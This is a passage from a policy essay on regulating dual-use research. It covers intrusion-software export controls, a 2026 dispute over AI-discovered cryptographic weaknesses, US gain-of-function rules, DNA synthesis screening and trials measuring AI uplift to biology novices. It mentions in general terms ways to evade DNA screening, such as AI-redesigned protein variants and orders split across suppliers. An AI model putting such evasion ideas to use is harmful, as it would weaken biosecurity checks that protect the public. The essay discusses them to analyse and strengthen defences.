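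After more than 250 mostly hostile comments, the Commerce Department abandoned the draft and the United States went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members exempted technology shared to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The Commerce Department issued its own rule in October 2021. It lets exporters send most of these tools to most countries without a licence, but keeps tighter limits on sales to government users in countries such as China and Russia, and on any sale where the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

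The final version took eight years but is a sensible compromise. It keeps the new category but makes licensing depend on the buyer and the purpose. The control has also been of some use against the companies it targeted. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

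The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software did much less about NSO Group, the best-known spyware company. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, and its defence ministry approved NSO's exports. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a blacklist that restricts American companies from supplying it. The blacklisting did not require a definition of intrusion software and did not hinder researchers reporting bugs.

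### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

The NSA is worried about cryptography research again, though this time AI models are doing much of it. In July 2026, AI companies were still publishing such work openly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

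VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause.

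VandeHei could not establish whether all three complied, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two anonymous sources who say they did. One source says Anthropic paused its work in October, and Google's work reportedly stopped in November. The sources also say the NSA is considering further rules, including requiring security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography and giving the agency a first look at significant findings.

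On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement by three federal bodies on the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The statements may just refer to different systems and timescales, but the NSA's wording makes a better case for containment.

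Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they defended this kind of research, arguing that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it.

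For support it cited *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so her view is not disinterested, though most cryptographers have held a similar one since the 1970s.

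The voluntary review of the 1980s drew the line about where Goldwasser does. It allowed the research and asked only to see the results before publication. The 2026 request goes further in several respects:

| | Voluntary review, from about 1980 | NSA request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Finished papers | The research itself |
| Who it affects | A few dozen academics | Reportedly three companies |
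| Terms | Public, with reasons where feasible and an appeal | Private, with no known appeal |
| Public record | About 46 papers, two with problems | None |

The NSA has a better case now than it did then. The discoveries look like the major breakthrough it was waiting for in 1982, and people can now switch to the government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards rest on different mathematics and aren't affected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. A short delay would therefore protect people while they replace their encryption, which the 40-bit limit did not do.

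A complete halt to research is harder to justify. Everyone is moving to newer cryptography, so this is a bad time to stop looking for flaws in it. The pause could also waste whatever lead American companies have. One of the sources in Geo News said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A lead in general ability may not be the same as a lead in code-breaking, but on those figures a pause of much more than three months would be hard to defend. A pause also lacks an advantage of chip export controls, which can target physical shipments. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

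Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. One of the Reuters sources warned that if the government does this through clearances, some non-American cryptographers could have their own research classified and lose access to it, which would go further than even Davida's secrecy order did.

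## Rules on dangerous pathogen research

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results could also help someone cause harm. The term covers academic cryptography but comes up most often in biology, where an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory or someone could follow a published method to make a weapon. After the anthrax letters of 2001, a National Academies committee identified seven kinds of experiment that could make biological weapons easier to develop. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to advise it on dual-use biological research.

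Since 2011 the government has rewritten its rules several times, mostly because of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The great majority of this research is harmless. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) found 20,099 papers that used the term in the title or abstract, and only 145 seemed to concern dangerous work. Nearly three quarters of all the papers dealt with human genes and mentioned no microbe. Regulators have tried to identify the dangerous work with lists of organisms and, more recently, a list of outcomes.

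### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. That September Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it could pass between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar work. Both teams had US government funding and submitted their papers to the journals Science and Nature.

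In December 2011 the advisory board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board judged that the benefits, such as better vaccines or earlier warning of dangerous mutations in birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. The board had no legal power over the journals. Its plan was an early attempt at staged access, since approved researchers would still get the full papers.

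The attempt failed partly because no agency would take on the job of passing the details to people who needed them, as board member Ken Berns explained in *One Study, Two Paths*. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva called for full publication. The board then read revised manuscripts with more information on how the viruses spread, decided that the work was less dangerous than it had first seemed, and reversed itself. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May.

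The Dutch government also regarded Fouchier's paper as an export. The health minister told parliament in March 2012 that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a licence, as CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reported. Fouchier at first planned to publish without one, at the risk of six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, but eventually applied for one and received it. Erasmus still went to court over the principle. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) recounts that the government won in 2013, but an appeal court annulled the ruling two years later, holding that there had been no case to hear because Fouchier already had his licence. The litigation therefore left open whether a government can require a licence to publish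 a virology paper, much as Daniel Bernstein's encryption case ended without a final ruling.

About 40 flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the halt lasted a year.

### Fifteen agents

In 2012, during the dispute, the US issued its first policy defining dual-use biology for all federal funders. It covered only research on 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and only when scientists could reasonably expect one of seven outcomes, such as a more harmful or more transmissible agent. The list included highly pathogenic bird flu but no coronavirus.

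In 2014 the government paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses while it commissioned a study of the risks and benefits. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such experiments before funding them. The framework defined the pathogens it covered by their properties rather than by name. It applied to those likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, if an experiment would enhance either property.

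Covid showed the weakness of rules that required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Critics of risky research saw the pandemic as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses, since this one had killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected and still caused a global disaster (Zimmer and Mueller, New York Times, 2023). In May 2024 the Biden administration lowered the severity threshold and expanded the separate list of agents from 15 to more than 100. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu papers, gave the new policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

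| Rule | Agents covered | What brings an experiment under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Any of seven outcomes |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Enhancing either property |
| 2024 policy | Over 100 listed agents, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | Any of nine outcomes for listed agents; creating or enhancing a potential pandemic pathogen |
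| 2025 order and 2026 policy | Any pathogen or toxin | The seven outcomes of 2012, if the consequences for society could be serious |

The people who would have had to apply the 2024 policy liked it less than Lipsitch did. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but complained of undefined terms, missing federal guidance and unfunded paperwork. One said that staff "literally don't know how to apply this". Another feared that two institutions would read the same rules and do opposite things. The study recorded the opinions of an invited group and did not measure hours or dollars, and agencies still had about seven months to explain the policy. But the participants included people whose job is to apply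 such rules, and their confusion suggests that a longer list and more outcomes had not made the judgement easier.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for its replacement, so the policy was never tested in practice.

### The 2025 suspensions

The order directed agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research until the replacement was ready. In June, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told grant holders in its *Implementation Update* (2025) to review their own projects by the end of the month. NIH would not accept requests for exceptions.

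By July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, a disease that kills over a million people a year. Officials had flagged 12 of these under the outcome covering resistance to treatment. The group describes most of the suspended studies as ordinary work to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

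NIH's own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe before Matthew Memoli, the agency's deputy director, added them to the list. In a statement that OncoDaily republished as *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH countered that Memoli had asked for every project that might qualify and that staff had wrongly narrowed the list. Even by that account, the agency stopped work that its specialists considered harmless. NIH called the pause temporary, but it has been long. In May 2025 the agency told researchers to expect the new policy within 120 days, and the policy arrived almost eleven months after that deadline.

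### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released on July 28, 2026, restricts two categories of federally funded research: dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern". The second category covers any life-sciences work involving a country, institution or person on a government list, and risky work in countries with inadequate oversight. Agencies may not fund the listed parties, but they may fund risky work in other countries after assessing the threat and the local institution's ability to supervise it.

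Gain-of-function research is dangerous, under the policy, if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making an agent's effects more harmful
2. weakening beneficial immunity or a vaccine's protection against it
3. making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
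5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These outcomes are nearly the same as those of 2012. The important change is that they now apply to any agent, which the policy describes as "a shift from the previous list-based approach to a risk-based approach". An agent is any microorganism, toxin or infectious material that can harm a living thing, spoil food or damage equipment, a definition that includes bread mould. The policy therefore relies mainly on the requirement of serious consequences for society to exclude ordinary microbiology.

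The 2012 wording on immunity and vaccines covered only work without a clinical or agricultural justification. The 2026 version also drops this exception and replaces it with a footnote under which the benefits of research towards medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the possible harm. It is unclear whether a large enough benefit could take an experiment out of the banned category.

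The new approach has an advantage when the danger has no precedent. Another footnote bans funding for the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one, so there is no record of harm, and a list of known pathogens would probably not include them. This is a new-class framing followed by containment, at a time when containment disrupts very little because few people have invested in the technology.

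The policy sets up a long review for everything short of the ban. Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, they write a full assessment and a plan to ensure that no dangerous gain of function occurs. A single national review body then makes a recommendation to the funder, ideally within 90 days, or 30 in an emergency or a matter of national security. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their work was not covered.

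The policy bans experiments with a "substantial risk" of one of the outcomes and requires review of those that experts would expect to produce one with "non-trivial likelihood", but it puts no number on either phrase. If specialists think a study has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible, one university might send it for review and another might abandon it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch, who wants strict controls, complaining that implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

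The penalties push scientists towards caution. Someone who fails to recognise and report that an experiment has unexpectedly come under the rules may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years, while dropping a borderline experiment carries no such penalty.

### What the list missed and what the ban stops

The case for abandoning the list is fairly strong. Among the papers that Godbold and colleagues examined, 15 reported experiments that clearly met at least one of the seven outcomes. Twelve of those involved bacteria or viruses, and none used a "select agent", the legal category from which the government drew its 2012 list. A rule tied to that list would have missed all 12. However, the paper does not show that these experiments endangered the public. Some involved common microbes such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, and meeting one of the outcomes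 satisfies only half of the 2026 definition.

The riskiest work is also rare. Michael Imperiale, a virologist quoted in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), thought that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did gain-of-function research of concern, only a handful of them in the United States. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) reported that some experts doubted that mutations from experiments with potential pandemic pathogens would help anyone monitoring outbreaks. If so, a ban confined to those few laboratories would sacrifice little.

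The 2025 suspensions were much broader than that. They also suggest that the definition lacks a baseline. Drug-resistant tuberculosis already infects patients around the world, so a laboratory strain with the same resistance may add little risk, while a flu virus with a new ability to spread between mammals could add a great deal. Both count as making an agent worse, and the policy does not expressly require reviewers to compare the result with strains already in circulation. The tuberculosis projects look wrongly contained for this reason, though confirming that would require checking each one.

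Virologists' objections to the 2026 policy are partly predictions. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought officials intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down broad categories of work would hamper the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The policy expressly allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. This answers part of the complaint but doesn't help scientists whose basic research might lead to such products or countermeasures.

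Some experience supports these warnings. At a 2025 workshop, Gronvall attributed gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 virus now infecting birds and cows to the difficulty of doing research on it. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) quotes her conclusion that "there is a cost" to such barriers. The loss is hard to measure because nobody knows what the missing studies would have found, and the benefit of preventing accidents is just as hard to measure.

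The clearest drawback so far is the delay. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency's guidance and the national review body were in place. The body was due within 90 days and guidance for institutions within 120, although another passage of the policy gives agencies 180 days for their guidance. By early December the government did not appear to have announced either, and scientists whose work stopped in July 2025 were still waiting for a decision on whether it was dangerous.

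NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) is closer to Segal's suggestion. It proposes extending NIH's laboratory safety rules from work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, while reducing the administrative burden on low-risk research. This would be absorption, because existing local biosafety committees would do much of the work.

### Designs on a computer

The 2026 policy treats AI differently from laboratory work. A federally funded scientist may use a model to design a new form of a biological agent, because purely computational research is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". If the scientist then proposes to make the agent, the same review or ban applies as for any other proposal. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

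The exception depends on who takes part, not on how dangerous the design is. A harmless protein model could lose its funding because of a partner at a listed Chinese institute, while an American team could design something alarming with no review under this policy. The exception fits poorly with the rest of the document, which counts information hazards among the possible harms to society. It also contrasts with the new-class framing in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes the plan's warning that AI could "create new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens.

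The line protects much valuable work. Scientists use AI to design antibodies, vaccines and other proteins, and a model can produce far more candidates than anyone will build. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in biology, told the 2025 workshop that such designs are hypotheses on a computer and raise concern as biological agents only when someone makes them. She added that AI helped more with ideas and design than with building and testing, and that the data needed to design a highly transmissible virus did not exist. On that evidence, the laboratory was the sensible place for a checkpoint.

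But AI has advanced a good deal since then, and the argument holds only while building remains difficult. Suppose that one group in ten can produce a working design for some dangerous agent and one in a thousand can build it. If the two abilities are independent, one group in 10,000 can do both. Publishing a design raises that to one in a thousand, which is a serious increase, but the difficulty of building still stops nearly everyone. Now suppose that automation lets half of all groups build from a working design, while only one in 10,000 can produce one. Publication then raises the share from one in 20,000 to one in two. The design would then be the dangerous part, and the policy doesn't restrict it.

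The checkpoint also covers only some of the people who might build a design. The ban applies to federal funding, so a privately funded company with no federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. A terrorist would be breaking existing criminal law, but is unlikely to apply for a grant. A scientist could therefore release a design and a stranger could build it without either of them facing review, even though the scientist would need permission to do both steps.

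Reviewing every design would work poorly because reviewers would have to find a few dangerous files among a mass of harmless ones. Withholding the data behind a model also has problems. Stuart thought it would make models less useful for countermeasures and probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker, who could retrain them on other data. A workshop participant suggested that experts review a paper before publication if a model could design a novel pathogen with high fidelity. This seems better because it would leave most computational biology alone and would apply before anyone had built the pathogen.

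The government could give its new monitoring group a trigger of that kind. So far the group has no stated threshold, deadline or power to act, and the policy as a whole needs a review only every four years. Until that changes, the first outside check on a dangerous design may be the company that receives an order for its DNA. A separate national policy, described in CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, covers the screening of such orders.

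## DNA synthesis screening and trials of AI's help to novices

Anyone who wants to build a virus from a computer file needs DNA, and most laboratories buy theirs online. The customer uploads a sequence, and a company makes the DNA and ships it. A company that checks its orders can catch a dangerous one whether the design came from an AI model, a published paper or the customer's own work.

DNA synthesis screening limits who can get certain DNA, but as a response to AI it is absorption, because it leaves AI models alone and relies on a defence set up for an older problem. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Software for screening orders existed by the mid-2000s, and in 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop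 voluntary safeguards.

Some attackers can avoid DNA synthesis screening. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity expert who criticised the July 2026 research policy, warns that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in Science.

### How suppliers check orders

A DNA supplier that screens orders uses software to compare each one with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. An order that matches may still be legitimate, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, and a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want the dangerous version. So the supplier also verifies who the customer is and whether the purpose makes sense. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, need a check built into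 the machine.

DNA synthesis screening was voluntary in the United States for most of its history. A 2024 federal framework made it a condition of government funding for life-sciences research, but relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. The White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Anyone spending federal life-sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the standards agency NIST has verified. Suppliers must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop DNA synthesis machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will test the screeners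 by trying to get dangerous orders past them.

The penalties resemble those for pathogen research, except that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. But the policy doesn't cover private companies or individuals that take no federal money.

| Place | Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | November 2026 policy | Binds recipients of federal life-sciences funding; full force in October 2027 |
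| United States, Congress | Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not enacted |
| California | AB 1864 | Signed on September 30 but not yet in force; covers suppliers whoever their customers are |
| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary; ministers are considering legislation |
| European Union | Biotech Act | Commission proposal that would make screening mandatory for some products |

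California's law has a wider reach than the federal policy but weaker tests. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a supplier that makes or sells DNA in the state will have to follow the federal framework and post a statement that it does. Violations could cost up to $5,000 a day, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law names the 2024 version of the framework and excludes any successor unless the legislature amends the law. The federal government replaced that version five weeks after the governor signed the bill, so California will be enforcing an outdated standard when the law takes effect, which should be on January 1, 2027. An opinion article in The Scientist, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, credits California for acting but warns that suppliers and customers could easily get around rules that vary by state.

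The new federal policy has gaps too. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes it but told Science that an attacker might split an order among several suppliers so that no single piece looks alarming. Record-keeping helps investigators more than screeners when orders are split. Gronvall noted that the rules exclude the many older benchtop machines already in use and apply only in the United States. The second gap may narrow, since foreign suppliers will need certification to sell to American universities. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

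Screening is fairly cheap, partly because free software is available. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio can't be very precise, because it depends on how often someone would otherwise attempt an attack, which nobody knows. But the costs are low enough that the benefits would probably still exceed them even if the estimate were far off.

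*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have about a 72% chance of facing a competent check. An attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen would do much better, which is presumably why another goal is to keep that information uncertain.

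### Proteins that the software did not recognise

AI can also weaken DNA synthesis screening. Screening software flags sequences that resemble known threats, but protein-design models can change much of a protein's sequence while largely preserving its shape and perhaps its function. In a study published in Science in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft used openly available models to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. Existing screening tools did not reliably detect them.

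The researchers treated this like a software vulnerability and told suppliers and governments privately. The developers of screening tools updated their products before the paper came out, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. The team also arranged for a non-profit to vet scientists who wanted the sensitive data, which no agency would do for the bird flu papers in 2012.

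That result is encouraging for absorption because an existing defence failed and its owners repaired it within months. But the 97% covers variants that a computer predicted would work. Nobody made the proteins in this study, so some of the missed variants may be harmless and some of the excluded ones may be harmful. The remaining 3% matters less if a supplier reports every flagged order, because repeated attempts would then leave a record.

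A bigger problem would be a harmful protein that resembles nothing in the database. Screening has the same weakness here as the old lists of pathogens. One possible remedy is to watermark the proteins that AI tools design. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that does this without damaging the proteins' function. A watermark could help a supplier recognise an AI design, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one. Testing screeners regularly against new AI designs seems more dependable, and NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to do so.

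### A letter that avoids the framing dispute

In June 2026 a large group of scientists, executives and former officials sent Congress a letter asking it to make screening mandatory for everyone. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces the letter. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of companies that make DNA, and several people from earlier disputes about technology. Martin Hellman signed it, although his cryptography research once alarmed the NSA. So did Lawrence Lessig, and Sayash Kapoor, who argues for treating AI as a normal technology.

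They could agree because support for screening, in the letter's words, "does not depend on any particular view of AI". If AI is an accelerant that only increases the number of people who try to order dangerous DNA, a supplier can still refuse them. If AI is something new that gives these people an unprecedented ability, most of them will still need the DNA.

Some signatories also have commercial reasons to support the proposal. A rule on DNA suppliers puts no new duty on AI developers, and suppliers that already screen would like their competitors to bear the same cost. Neither interest makes the proposal wrong, and the biosecurity case for screening is older than today's AI companies. But the letter shouldn't count as agreement that screening is enough, since people who also want limits on models could sign it without changing their position.

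The letter calls the evidence on present-day AI biosecurity threats "genuinely mixed". That is accurate, and the mixture comes largely from measuring different things.

### What 153 novices did in eight weeks

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score on a written test does not show that a beginner with the same model could do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology work in a real laboratory.

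Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless type used in gene therapy. Participants got safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the results don't merely reflect refusals.

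Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish. The secondary results were more favourable to AI:

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
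| Same task, only people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and its completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The third row of the table also leaves out everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. AI probably helped a little, particularly at the start of a task.

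The models gave usable step-by-step help with growing cells, but for another task they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. As the weeks passed, AI users thought less of the models' help, while those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Five of the 76 beginners in the internet group did the core work in eight weeks without AI, so the baseline for this task is above zero. Under an accelerant framing, AI should be compared with that baseline. The figure probably overstates what a would-be attacker could do, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain anything in secret, and were making a harmless virus.

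### Large gains on a computer

In a second trial, also from February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available.

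The two findings are compatible because a model can answer a written problem, but it can't handle a pipette, and it can't detect that a flask of cells looks cloudy unless someone shows it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that some of the information the models could provide never reached the user. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

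Regulators will find it hard to choose one number for "uplift", because the gain was fourfold on the computer tasks but not significant for completed laboratory work. The laboratory result is the better guide to the current danger of someone making a virus. But the computer result may be the better forecast of future danger, because clearer explanations from models, or machines that do more of the laboratory handling, would let novices use knowledge that the models already have.

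### Why a trial of novices cannot settle the question

The laboratory trial was small for an outcome this rare. Its 95% confidence interval puts the AI group's rate of finishing the core work between about a quarter of the internet group's rate and 2.6 times that rate. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI had raised completion to at least 20%, about triple the internet group's rate. The trial could therefore rule out a dramatic improvement but not a doubling, which might matter a great deal if many people tried.

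The models tested are also out of date. In an essay for METR, one of the trial's organisers notes that developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running. The organiser proposes running a trial about every six months and argues that the main obstacle is finding people who can do it. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a leading AI company, but it took four people more than a year. No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models seems to have appeared.

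Even a large trial with the newest models would mainly measure acceleration if it kept the same design, in which participants repeat something biologists already know how to do. At most, it could show that AI makes a known task easier. A new class of capability would mean that AI lets someone do what nobody could do before. Trained biologists are the most likely to manage that, and novices could keep failing for years after experts had succeeded.

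There is some evidence on experts, but it concerns written work. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Reviewers considered none of the plans fully workable. This is significant uplift for people who start with far more skill than novices, and the model was newer than any in the novice trials. The trial does not show whether the AI-assisted plans would have gone any better in a laboratory, or whether they contained anything that experts could not eventually have worked out themselves.

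A better test of the new-class framing would recruit teams of experienced biologists and give them a harmless design problem that no published method solves. Half the teams would use the latest AI, and half would use conventional software and the internet. Independent judges who didn't know which teams had used AI would test the designs in a laboratory. The problem would have to be harmless for legal as well as ethical reasons, because the July 2026 research policy bars federal money for work that makes a pathogen more dangerous.

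Such a trial would be difficult. According to METR's essay, expert teams are harder to recruit than students, and success is harder to define in novel research. Even if none of 20 teams without AI solved the problem, their true success rate could be as high as about 14%, so the result would not show that the task was impossible without AI. But if 12 of 20 teams with AI succeeded, it would be harder to justify calling the capability a mere acceleration. Officials would also learn much more from that result than from another percentage point or two among novices.

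### If this happens, then do that

The National Academies study that Lynda Stuart co-chaired, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), recommends an "if-then" strategy that would let officials act before anyone has run such a trial. If scientists collect a certain kind of data, officials should monitor for the capability that models could learn from it. If that capability appears, they should watch for what people produce with it. An obvious trigger would be the creation of the data on highly transmissible viruses that Stuart described as missing.

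This suits a field in which evidence goes out of date quickly. In March 2025 the study concluded that no available AI tool could design a new virus from scratch. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that AI had written complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and 16 worked. These viruses are no danger to people, and the team had kept viruses that infect humans out of the model's training data. Under an if-then strategy, the result should still prompt officials to check how far the ability extends, but they would not first have to decide whether AI biology as a whole is a new class of danger.

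One weakness of the recommendation is that most of its "thens" call for more monitoring. A regulator also needs to decide in advance which result would justify restricting a model. METR's essay mentions a gain of 15 percentage points among novices as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. Added to the 2025 baseline, that gain would mean about 22% of novices finishing the core work, and a trial of roughly the same size could detect it. Expert teams would need a separate, probably lower trigger, since they start closer to being able to cause harm.

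The essay also advises AI companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since building filters for dangerous biology questions can take months. It accepts that a developer might release a model between trials and tighten the safeguards later, but that works only while the developer controls access. Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for those models the trial would have to come before release.

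## Export controls on AI chips and model weights

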